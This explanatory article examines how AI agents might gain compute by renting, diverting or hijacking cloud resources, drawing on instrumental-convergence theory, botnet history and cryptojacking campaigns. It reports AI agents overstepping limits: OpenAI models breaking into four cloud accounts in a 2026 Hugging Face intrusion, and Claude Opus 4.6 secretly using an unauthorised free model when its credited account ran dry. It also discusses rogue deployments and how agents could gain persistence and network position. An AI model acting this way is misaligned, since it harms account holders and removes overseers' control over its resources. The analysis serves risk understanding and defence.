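# Rented and hijacked cloud compute as a way for AI agents to gain resources

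## Cloud computing, its tenants, and what an agent could gain from them

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over a network. A company that needs one server for an afternoon, or a thousand for a month, can rent them from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and pay for what it uses. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools to take many actions towards a goal. Many agents run on rented computers, and the people who set them up normally decide how much computing capacity they get. An agent could try to get more by renting computers itself or by taking over computers that other people rent. Criminals have long done both, often to mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense. In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents also used capacity or systems that nobody had meant them to use.

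### What a customer rents

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), from the US standards agency, is the usual definition of the cloud and lists five characteristics. Customers can get server time on their own, "without requiring human interaction with each service provider". They reach it over the network by standard means. The provider pools its machines among many customers, called tenants, who generally do not know exactly where their programs run. Capacity grows and shrinks with demand and often looks unlimited to customers. The provider also meters usage.

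Self-service matters most here because it lets a program place the order, and the definition doesn't require the customer to be a person. Metering works against an agent, though, because every hour of use appears on someone's bill.

Tenants can rent computing power in several forms. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. One physical server can host dozens, and a layer of software underneath keeps them separate. A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same machine, so it starts faster than a virtual machine but is usually less isolated. With a serverless function, the provider starts a small program on demand and stops it when it has finished, so the tenant never has to manage a machine. A sandbox is an isolated environment for untrusted code, such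 as code an AI model has just written, and providers build sandboxes from containers or virtual machines with extra restrictions. In all these forms, the program a tenant runs, together with its data and permissions, is called a workload.

Tenants create, change and delete all of this through the control plane, the provider's management interface. To use it, they need a credential, a password, key or token that proves identity. The control plane carries out any request that comes with a valid credential and falls within the credential's permissions. A program that holds an engineer's key can therefore order whatever the engineer could order. The main limit is the quota, a cap on how much of each resource an account may use at once. Providers tend to give new accounts low quotas, especially for GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models.

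### Who looks after what

Provider and tenant split the work of keeping intruders out. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. For a rented virtual machine, Amazon looks after the building, the hardware and the software that separates tenants. The customer looks after the applications, the firewall settings and the operating system inside the machine, including its security updates. For a storage or database product, Amazon also runs the operating system, while the customer remains responsible for the data, the encryption options and who has access. Even when the customer rents finished software, permissions and auditing remain the customer's responsibility, as the European research network GÉANT points out in its guide.

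Suppose a shop rents a virtual machine for its website and picks an easily guessed password. An intruder who logs in can read the shop's orders and run programs at the shop's expense. This is called a tenant compromise. It doesn't affect a bakery whose website runs on the same physical server, because the two virtual machines are still isolated from each other. In a platform compromise, the intruder breaks that isolation or gets into the systems the provider uses to run the service, which puts the bakery at risk too, even if its own password is strong.

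A provider can therefore truthfully say that nobody breached its platform even while an intruder is using it. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, the agent ran code inside one customer's container at the provider Modal. Modal said its isolation held. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, whose models were responsible, used the phrase "platform-level compromise" only for what happened at Hugging Face itself.

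### Three things to gain

The most obvious gain is processor time and memory, which an agent could use to run more programs, or more copies of itself, for longer. It could also turn this compute into money, for instance by mining cryptocurrency.

Network position is less obvious and can be more valuable. It means the systems a machine can reach, and the identity it appears to have, because of its place in the network. For example, a slow virtual machine inside a hospital's cloud account may be able to query a patient database that refuses all outside requests, even those from the fastest rented server.

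An agent could also gain persistence, which is access that survives a restart, a clean-up or the end of the run that obtained it. Most agent runs end when the task does, along with their sandboxes, but an agent with persistence would still have access afterwards.

An agent might try to gain computing resources even if its goal were as ordinary as fixing a bug. The classic argument for this predates the language models that drive today's agents. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful.

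The robot picks whatever actions lead to the most expected wins. More computing power lets it search deeper and so play better chess. Its goal places no value on other people's property, so a break-in counts only as a gain. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies the same argument to the other two gains. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to store its data redundantly and keep copies in different places, where the loss of any one matters less. It also has a reason to collect information, if need be by spying or breaking in, and for that it needs to be somewhere it can observe from. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

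In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of Bostrom's examples is extra computing power, which an agent could use to run faster or for longer. A modest goal does not remove the incentive. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recount them repeatedly, as long as it gave up nothing that mattered to it by doing so.

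Bostrom says that agents with no cheap way of acquiring resources may often find the effort not worthwhile. He had space probes in mind, but the condition applies rather well to the cloud, where an agent can get another server in minutes. If the bill goes to a stranger, the agent pays nothing and risks only being noticed.

Bostrom also argues that a software agent that can make exact duplicates of itself has little reason to protect any particular one. Losing nearly every machine it held would matter little to it, provided that something with the same goal carried on elsewhere.

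### How far the argument reaches

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put the idea into mathematics. An agent moves through a tree of choices, and each branch *t* leaves open a set *L(t)* of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A utility function *u* scores every outcome between 0 and 1. The value of a branch is the best expected score still available on it:

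*u(t)* = max *u(l)*, over all lotteries *l* in *L(t)*.

Tarsney draws *u* at random, favouring no outcome in advance, to represent ignorance about the agent's goals. Roughly, an aim is convergent if a random *u* is more likely than not to make it worth pursuing.

If branch A leaves open everything that branch B does and something more, then *u(A)* is at least as large as *u(B)* for every possible *u*, because the maximum is taken over a larger set. This applies to a spare server that costs nothing, carries no risk and can sit idle. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent aim can rank all the options an agent might face. When A opens some futures and closes others, which is better may depend on what the agent is after. Stealing a server seems to be that kind of choice if the theft might lead someone to shut the agent down, so the theory predicts much less about theft than about free, riskless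 capacity. Tarsney expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is far more than a few hijacked servers would provide.

David Thorstad (2026) raises a sharper objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the far stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad could use money for many things but would not necessarily rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Language models may have similar scruples. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the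 research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

I find no answer to this in Omohundro's chess robot, which has no scruples by construction.

But only the second of the three claims has to hold for an agent to take a small amount of computing capacity. Thorstad admits to sometimes bending such scruples, and using a stranger's GPU for an hour is less serious than robbing a bank. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what an agent does when its credit runs out halfway through a task.

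An agent with no grand ambition may still seek more resources if it has too few to finish its task, and such shortages are common. In May 2026, the podcast host Robert Wiblin described a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was given a password for an older model, GPT-3.5, and told to use it to solve a problem, but the account had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that only the output would be scored, searched online for someone offering a free AI model, and used that one. Developers routinely give models a task and a compute limit to finish it within, and Wiblin regards this as the main reason a model might have had, in mid-2026, to secretly set up agents of its own. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had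 both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

### The control program and the model

The value of a hijacked machine to an agent depends on which part of the agent it can host. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service that separates an agent into parts. The model produces text. A control program, called a harness, calls the model in a loop and passes the model's instructions to tools. A sandbox runs the code, and a log records every event. Anthropic first kept the harness, sandbox and log in one container, and the session was lost when the container failed. Now that they are separate, a new harness can read the log and resume where the last one stopped, and the sandbox can run in another company's cloud.

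Security was another reason for the change. In the old design, model-written code ran next to the credentials, and anyone who got them could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to those sessions. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* makes the same case for keeping the sandbox far from the credentials.

The control program mostly sends and receives text, so a small, cheap virtual machine can run it. A large model needs far more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory holds less than a tenth of that, so the model needs at least thirteen GPUs to store its parameters, plus memory for its computations. Smaller models fit on a single GPU but are less capable.

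Some agents depend on a model that stays on its developer's servers, as the models behind Claude and ChatGPT normally do. Such an agent could run its control program on a hijacked virtual machine and gain a network position, but it would have to call the developer every time it needed the model, and the developer can log or refuse those calls. No number of stolen GPUs would change that. A working credential for inference (running a trained model to produce output) would be more useful to the agent than the GPUs.

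The ranking of resources by value reverses for an agent built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Captured machines with enough GPU memory can run the whole agent, and the model's developer cannot shut it off. The same would be true of a closed model if someone copied its parameters out.

### Four routes to more capacity

An agent can come by extra capacity in four ways, which differ in whose account the provider sees.

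| Route | What the agent does | Account the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting assigned capacity | Uses machines it already has for a purpose its operators did not intend | The operators' |
| Renting | Gets capacity as a customer, for money or through a free offer | The agent's own, or one opened for it |
| Using another person's account | Orders or uses services with someone else's credential | The victim's |
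| Taking over a workload | Gets control of a program that another tenant is already running | The victim's, with no new order |

Diversion is the easiest because the agent is already on the machine, but it doesn't give the agent a new network position and usually ends when the run does. Rented compute can outlast the run for as long as somebody pays for it. The free model that Opus 4.6 found online counts as renting, even though there was no charge.

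Another person's account can give an agent access to the control plane, where it can use resources up to the victim's quota, which may be high for an established company. The intrusion shows up in the victim's bill. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services in the Hugging Face case. A captured workload gives the agent only the machine it runs on, which may be tiny, but the agent also gains that machine's place in the network, and the bill hardly changes if the agent uses little. Both of these routes compromise a tenant, and none of the four routes requires a flaw in the provider's own systems.

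## Botnets built from hijacked machines

Criminals were hijacking computers in large numbers long before AI agents existed. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines, called bots, controlled by one operator. Most bots have been home computers, routers and cameras, not cloud servers, so botnets are only a partial precedent for an agent that takes over rented machines. But researchers have measured some botnets closely, and police and companies have years of experience breaking them up.

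The operator sends the bots instructions through a system known as command and control. In the simplest design, every bot contacts the operator's server and waits for instructions, so one message to that server can set hundreds of thousands of machines to work. But if the police seize the server, or the domain name the bots use to find it, the operator loses control of the botnet, although the malicious program stays on the machines.

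### Mirai

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It infected devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by guessing factory-set passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. It spread from a single server at an American hosting company to about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. The number of infected devices was 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

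Devices infected with Mirai looked for new devices to infect by contacting internet addresses more or less at random. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored a block of 4.7 million addresses and recognized Mirai's messages by a quirk in them. They counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour. Adding up every address they saw would have given 55.4 million, an overcount, because internet providers keep giving the same device new addresses.

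Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months. Shortly before their count began, an attack on KrebsOnSecurity, the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, reached 623 gigabits per second. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cut many people off from Netflix and Twitter, though the attacker was probably after gaming servers. Bursztein concludes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that at least some of the largest Mirai botnets were for hire, because the mix of targets was so odd. One operator confessed to taking $10,000 from a Liberian internet provider to attack its competitor.

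Mirai split into many botnets after its author published the source code on 30 September 2016. The researchers later found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure. Three people pleaded guilty to charges that included work on the original botnet. The operator who was paid in the Liberian case also knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline, apparently by accident, and received a suspended sentence for it in Germany.

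No single operation ended Mirai, but much of the fall in its number of bots came at a few internet providers. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5% of its total, which suggests that the company acted against them. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely and patched them soon after the attack.

### 911 S5

The operator of 911 S5 sold network position rather than attacks. Customers of this residential proxy service paid by the IP address to send traffic through strangers' home computers, so that a bank or shop saw the address of an ordinary household.

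The U.S. Department of Justice announced the case in May 2024 in *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. According to the indictment, YunHe Wang hid malware in VPN programs and pirated software from 2014 to July 2022, gaining control of millions of home Windows computers. He allegedly took about $99 million from customers between 2018 and 2022 and ran the business from about 150 servers, roughly half of them leased from American companies.

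The US government estimates that customers of 911 S5 used its addresses to file 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, which cost more than $5.9 billion. Investigators first focused on 911 S5 because of a much smaller fraud, in which people used stolen credit cards to place 2,525 orders at the US military's online shop.

The department linked the 911 S5 botnet to 19 million internet addresses, but a botnet's address count can far exceed its number of computers. Mirai accumulated 55.4 million addresses in seven months, more than ninety times the most devices it ever had at one moment, and 911 S5 accumulated addresses for eight years. The public record gives no more exact count of 911 S5's computers than "millions".

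In May 2024 authorities arrested Wang and seized 23 domains, more than 70 servers and about $30 million in assets. Some of the domains belonged to a new service, which the U.S. Department of Justice described as an attempt to rebuild the old one.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The record attacks of 2025 and early 2026 came from a family of botnets that KrebsOnSecurity (2026) traces to Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024. In October 2025, Aisuru's operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices. Kimwolf could infect devices that a home router would normally shield from the internet. According to CyberScoop, it reached them through residential proxy networks, which are the same kind of business as 911 S5.

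The size of these botnets is uncertain. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, estimated in Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, that Aisuru had one to four million machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a combined total of more than three million for Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Most of the machines were video recorders, web cameras and routers. The operators launched attacks themselves and sold access to other criminals, some of whom demanded money from their victims. Aisuru alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands. The biggest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs.

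On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread so fast. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices. On 19 March American authorities seized domains and virtual servers that the four botnets used for command and control, while police in Canada and Germany pursued their suspected operators. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. Its sources had named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other main suspect.

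### Traffic, not computation

These operators controlled millions of machines, but they sold traffic and IP addresses rather than computing power, mostly because of the machines' hardware.

Mirai's bots were very weak. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most of them searched for victims at under 250 bytes per second. That is a low estimate because the bots also performed other tasks, but Slammer, an earlier worm, searched at about 6,000 times that rate. Mirai infections were also short-lived, because restarting a device removed the malware and rival botnets removed each other's. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices to study how Mirai and its relatives spread, and found that they would die out if their operators did not keep starting new infections.

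A DDoS attack can tolerate unreliable devices and slow connections. Each device sends junk traffic independently, so losing a thousand of them only slightly reduces the total. Many home connections can send 10 megabits per second, and three million devices sending at that rate would produce 30 terabits per second. Using a device as a proxy takes even less bandwidth, because the customer is paying for its IP address.

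Such machines are very poorly suited to running a large AI model. Spreading a trillion-parameter model over cameras with 100 megabytes of free memory each would take 10,000 cameras, and the data for each new word would have to pass through all of them in turn. At 20 milliseconds per camera, each word would take more than three minutes, and the process would fail if any one camera restarted. Mining cryptocurrency suits hijacked machines better because it splits into independent pieces.

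Weak hardware can't fully explain why botnet operators sell addresses rather than computation. 911 S5 ran on Windows computers, many of which could have done useful calculations, and its operator still sold addresses. Presumably that paid better, because anyone can rent a processor cheaply but a stranger's home IP address is hard to get honestly. The demand has lasted. In July 2026 the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network that *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links to variants of Mirai. A month later American authorities disrupted a botnet that the China-linked group QTFY used to conceal attacks on US government agencies, according to *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers* (Ahmed, 2026).

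### What takedowns achieve

A takedown usually starts with a court order that lets the authorities seize domains and servers, often with help from the companies that host them. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean, Google and Oracle, among others, for their assistance in the Aisuru case. Once the command servers are offline, the bots stop receiving commands.

Taking down a botnet is harder if it has no central server. Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, passed its instructions from one infected computer to another. At the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries disrupted it by exploiting that design, cutting off more than 15,000 computers (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). CrowdStrike called it the company's most complex botnet takedown yet, though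 Sality was a small fraction of Mirai's size.

Cutting machines off from a botnet does not clean them. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that finding and repairing the infected computers is the longer task. The next operator can still hijack a camera with a guessable password. Clean-up works best when one company can update the devices, as Deutsche Telekom could. It works badly when nobody maintains them, and worse when the manufacturer is complicit. In November 2026, Google disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reported that Google traced the back door to the devices' built-in software and accused the maker, Videostrong, of selling criminals access.

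The effect of the March 2026 operation is hard to judge. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of the year, down from 805 in the second, and noted that the fall coincided with the operation. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) called the operation the likely cause. But Cloudflare (2026) had reported that such attacks rose more than sixfold in the second quarter, right after the operation. If the operation reduced the largest attacks, it took months. Network-layer attacks of all sizes kept rising, from 10 million in the first quarter to 18.2 million in the third.

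Nobody seems to have published a general figure for how often botnets come back. In all three cases here something came back, though not always the same botnet. A year after Mirai's first attacks, a security firm still found signs of infection at 34,062 addresses, down from 184,258 in an earlier count, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017). Wang allegedly tried to relaunch 911 S5 under a new name. Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot followed Aisuru and Kimwolf. In August 2026, ten years after Mirai appeared, traffic that Cloudflare classifies as Mirai still made up 46.5% of the attack data it blocked at the network level. Takedowns have removed particular operators and their botnets, but badly protected machines have remained available after each one.

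### How far the analogy with agents goes

An agent with a botnet like Mirai would have hundreds of thousands of IP addresses and enough traffic to knock a website offline, but it couldn't run a large model on the hijacked devices. It would still need a few much more powerful computers elsewhere. The human operators' botnets also all relied on a small number of ordinary servers, many of them rented, and successful takedowns have targeted those servers. If an agent's model stays with its developer, the developer's machines serve as the command server, and the developer can cut the agent off without going to court.

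Bostrom's point that an agent with many copies can survive losing nearly all of them holds only while something replaces the losses. Griffioen's finding implies that for Mirai and its relatives, this took constant work by the operators. A capable agent could perhaps do that work itself, at any hour and without getting bored, and might do it better than the criminals did. The history of botnets doesn't show whether it would, because the bots ran simple fixed programs and people made the decisions.

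The same difference matters after a takedown. A Mirai bot cut off from its operator's servers can keep searching for vulnerable devices, but it can't infect them, because a program on the operator's side installs the malware. It also can't receive new attack orders. A copy of an agent that still had access to a model could keep pursuing its goal and make new plans. The closest known botnet to this is Sality, which lasted 23 years and whose computers passed instructions to one another.

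Of the measures used against botnets, arrest is the least applicable to AI agents. Botnet operators had names, bank accounts and something to lose, and at least some of them stopped when the police came, but prison doesn't threaten an agent. If a person set the agent up to hijack computers, the police can arrest that person, but the agent may keep running. If it began hijacking them in the middle of an ordinary task, there may be no human culprit to find. An agent would also leave fewer of the traces that exposed botnet operators. Fraud by its customers led investigators to the 911 S5 botnet, but an agent using the machines itself would need no customers.

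However, botnet operators have long benefited from the fact that nobody looks after home cameras, and an agent on cloud machines would lack this advantage. A camera's owner gets no bill for the stolen traffic and may never learn of it, whereas a cloud server has a tenant who pays for it and a provider who can switch it off remotely. Criminals use cloud servers anyway. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that hijacked cloud servers have helped to make DDoS attacks more intense. These servers are far more powerful than cameras, so they would be worth the greater risk of discovery for an agent that needs substantial computing power.

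## Cryptojacking in the cloud

Criminals who hijack cloud servers often use them for cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. To mine a currency such as Monero, computers compete to add the next batch of payments to its public record by making huge numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares out the coins. A miner's expected income is proportional to the number of guesses, so any processor can earn something, and the miner needs no customers. Cryptojacking is a closer precedent than botnets for an AI agent short of computing power, because the cryptojacker takes the computation itself, often from machines that a cloud customer rents by the hour.

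### Google's fifty machines

The best-known figures come from Google Cybersecurity Action Team's *Threat Horizons* (2021), which covers 50 recently compromised machines in customers' Google Cloud accounts. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on 43 of them (86%). They used five to search the internet for other vulnerable systems and four to attack other targets. One machine sent spam, and one took part in DDoS attacks. Some machines served several purposes. The intruders did not seem to be aiming to steal data.

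Intruders took over one vulnerable machine only half an hour after it went online, and 40% of the machines in less than eight hours. Google's analysts concluded that the intruders were scanning Google's whole range of addresses rather than targeting particular customers. Among the mining machines whose timeline the analysts could reconstruct, 58% had downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of the break-in. That speed suggests the downloads were scripted, and Google thought it nearly impossible for a person to intervene in time.

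The sample is small, and Google did not explain how it chose the 50. The 58% applies only to mining machines with a known timeline, so it describes at most 25 machines. Mining is also easy to notice, so a sample of discovered intrusions probably overstates how common it is. An intruder who used a hijacked machine only lightly might never have entered the sample.

Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 10 Is Out* (2024) quotes a lower figure from Google, which found that mining was the motive for nearly 59% of intrusions in the first half of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on machines and the other on intrusions.

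Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, shows cryptojackers among the first to exploit new software flaws. In December 2025, several groups of intruders had mining software running about 48 hours after the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for building websites. Google found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation had shrunk from weeks to days.

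Google also published figures from Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates intrusions at all the major cloud providers. Mining hardly features in those cases. The intruders went after data in 73% of them and hijacked the victim's resources in only 5%, and Google's examples of hijacking are phishing pages and text-message scams. I suspect the difference mostly reflects which victims call Mandiant. A company that finds a Monero miner on one of its servers can just delete the server, so it has less need of investigators than a company whose customer data has been stolen.

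### How the intruders got in

Most of the intrusions in the 2021 sample took little skill. In *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users*, Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021) blamed many successful attacks on "poor hygiene and a lack of basic control implementation". Almost half of the 50 machines had a weak password, no password, or an interface that accepted commands from anyone. The table compares that sample with Google's two most recent sets of figures.

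| Way in | 2021 sample | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 48% | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Flaws in software the customer installed | 26% | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Misconfiguration | 12% | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed interface | not listed | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Leaked credentials | 4% | not listed | not listed |

Misconfiguration means the customer set something up wrongly, for instance by opening a private system to the whole internet. Leaked credentials are typically keys that a programmer accidentally published with some code. Google changed its categories between editions, so only the large differences mean much.

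The largest change is the jump in the share of break-ins through software flaws in late 2025. The figure for early 2025 may be too low, because Google Cloud gives the same 2.9% for all software flaws and for only those that let an outsider run programs on the machine. Even so, software flaws overtook weak credentials for the first time in Google's figures. Google thinks this may be because its stricter default settings closed off the easier ways in. That explanation favors Google, but it fits the fall in weak credentials and misconfiguration. AI may push the share of software flaws up further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) reported a measurable effect of AI on how fast people find and exploit such flaws.

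Mandiant's cases differ here too, with software flaws accounting for 2% of them and stolen or misused identities for 83%. Intruders who search the whole internet get into whatever systems are unprotected, while those who want a particular company's data are more likely to trick an employee over the phone or use a stolen key. Keys can stay valid for years. In one of Mandiant's cases, an intruder got into a company in late 2025 with Amazon keys that had probably leaked in 2022.

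### Amazon's November 2025 campaign

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* follows a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, from the first login to the clean-up. The attackers used stolen credentials for customers' accounts, with permissions close to an administrator's. AWS does not explain how the attackers got them. They exploited no flaw in Amazon's own systems, so this was a series of tenant compromises.

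The attackers worked from another company's servers. They checked each account's quota to see how much compute they could order, then ordered it with a script. Miners were running within 10 minutes of the first access.

In some attacks, the attackers created more than 50 clusters of containers. In AWS's example, a cluster was set to run ten copies of the mining program with 16 virtual processors each, so 50 such clusters would have 8,000 virtual processors.

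The attackers also set up 14 groups of virtual machines. Each group was set to start with 20 machines and could grow to 999, for a total of 280 at the start and nearly 14,000 at the limit. An ordinary account's quota would keep the total far below that limit. The attackers requested GPUs and AI chips for some groups and ordinary processors for others. Once the groups could grow no further, the attackers ordered machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

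The attackers also tried to keep the machines and their access to the accounts. They changed a setting so that the machines took longer to delete, which can disrupt automatic clean-up. They also left behind a serverless function that anyone on the internet could call, and a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing. If the victim had deleted only the mining machines, the attackers could have kept some of this access.

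Amazon's engineers discovered the campaign when they saw similar techniques in many customers' accounts. A single customer could not have seen that pattern, but there were other signs within each account. Someone was using the credentials from an unfamiliar network and location and making unusual requests. The new machines were also contacting known mining pools.

Amazon alerted the affected customers, but under the shared responsibility model they had to do most of the clean-up themselves, including deleting the machines and dealing with the stolen credentials. The mining program is no longer available from Docker Hub, the public library of container software where the attackers had stored it. It had been downloaded more than 100,000 times by then, though one victim could account for many of those downloads. AWS still called the campaign "ongoing" when it published its report, so these measures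 had ended the mining in some accounts without stopping the attackers.

AWS does not say how many victims there were, how much the mining cost them in total or how long the miners ran. Its report is also an advertisement for GuardDuty, the AWS monitoring service that raised the alerts, and it describes only customer accounts in which GuardDuty detected the mining.

### What the miner earns and what the victim pays

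Mining cryptocurrency on cloud servers costs far more than it earns for anyone who pays for the servers. The security company Sysdig (2022) estimated that an attacker generates $430,000 in cloud bills to earn $8,100 in cryptocurrency, or about $53 in bills for every dollar earned.

Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, explains where this comes from. Sysdig studied TeamTNT, a cryptojacking group active since late 2019 that may have had only one member. Its researchers found the addresses of ten Monero wallets by analysing the group's malware, and traced payments of about 40 coins to them. At the price of around April 2022, the coins were worth $8,100, or just over $200 each. The researchers then ran experiments on many types of Amazon virtual machine and found that mining one coin cost a median of about $11,000. A faster machine mines a coin sooner, but its hourly price is higher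 in roughly the same proportion. The ratio is therefore:

cost per dollar mined = cost of mining one coin ÷ price of one coin ≈ $11,000 ÷ $203 ≈ 54,

which matches Sysdig's 53 apart from rounding.

The group probably had other wallets that Sysdig did not find. Counting them would raise both the earnings and the costs, leaving the ratio unchanged. But if the price of Monero doubled and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to about 27.

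A more serious problem is that the $430,000 is an estimate of what the computing would have cost at Amazon's prices, not a total of the victims' bills. TeamTNT largely broke into servers that its victims were already running, and a tenant who rents a server by the hour usually pays the same whether or not someone else is mining on it. Many of these victims may have lost speed rather than money. The ratio is a better guide to cases like the November 2025 campaign, in which the attackers ordered new machines and every hour of mining added to the bill.

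Suppose an attacker orders machines worth $1,000 a day on somebody else's account and keeps them for three days. At Sysdig's ratio, the victim owes $3,000 and the attacker gets about $57 in Monero. Anyone who paid for the machines would lose money, but the attacker paid nothing for them, so the $57 is almost all profit.

The thief also has good reason to order as many machines as possible straight away, because another hundred cost the thief nothing and bring in a little more money, and the victim may cut off access at any moment. In November 2025, the attackers kept ordering machines until they reached the accounts' limits.

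The income from each machine is tiny. TeamTNT allegedly took over more than 10,000 systems in one campaign. If all of the $8,100 had come from those systems, they would have earned less than 81 cents each on average. Even if the true income was ten times higher, breaking into them by hand would not be worthwhile. TeamTNT could operate at this scale because it had automated the break-ins and managed the captured machines from a single control panel.

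An intruder can make far more money from the systems a machine can access than from mining cryptocurrency on its processor. Google Cloud describes a 2025 break-in at a cryptocurrency company, probably by a North Korean group. The group moved from an employee's laptop into the company's cloud account, then into its customer database, and withdrew cryptocurrency worth several million dollars. That is hundreds of times the mining proceeds Sysdig could trace to TeamTNT.

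### Mining in serverless functions

Serverless functions are an even worse place to mine. Muir's *Cado Discovers Denonia* describes Denonia, a Monero miner and the first known malware made specifically for Lambda, Amazon's serverless service. According to SecurityWeek's *Denonia*, the researchers found samples that someone had uploaded in January and February 2022 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. The uploads don't show that Denonia ever ran in a victim's account.

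There seems to be no published figure for Denonia's earnings, but each run can't have earned much. Amazon stops a Lambda function after 15 minutes at most, and a run of that length costs well under a dollar. At Sysdig's ratio, such a run would earn the attacker less than two cents. An attacker could start many functions at once, but would then reach the account's quota, as with virtual machines.

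Muir warns that break-ins are hard to detect and investigate because serverless functions are short-lived and so numerous. A function may therefore be useful to an intruder who wants something other than processor time. The attackers in the Amazon campaign also created one, but they mined on containers and virtual machines, and AWS lists the function among their methods of keeping access.

### How miners give themselves away

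A miner earns more by using more processors and running each one at full capacity all the time, which makes mining conspicuous. A server that used to be lightly used at night runs at full load around the clock. Large machines appear in an account that has never ordered any like them. If nobody notices sooner, the tenant gets an unexpectedly high bill at the end of the month.

Heavy load alone is weak evidence of cryptojacking, because a weather simulation can also keep thousands of processors busy for days. To help customers distinguish mining from legitimate work, Google Cloud advises them to label projects that do legitimate heavy computing and to set alerts for unexpected costs. New machines are a better sign in an account whose needs rarely change. An invoice is strong evidence, but the miners in Amazon's campaign needed only 10 minutes to start, and a monthly bill could arrive weeks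 after that.

Google also runs a programme that helps some paying customers with the cost of mining it failed to detect, if they follow its security advice. Google evidently expects to miss some miners, even though they are among the most conspicuous intruders.

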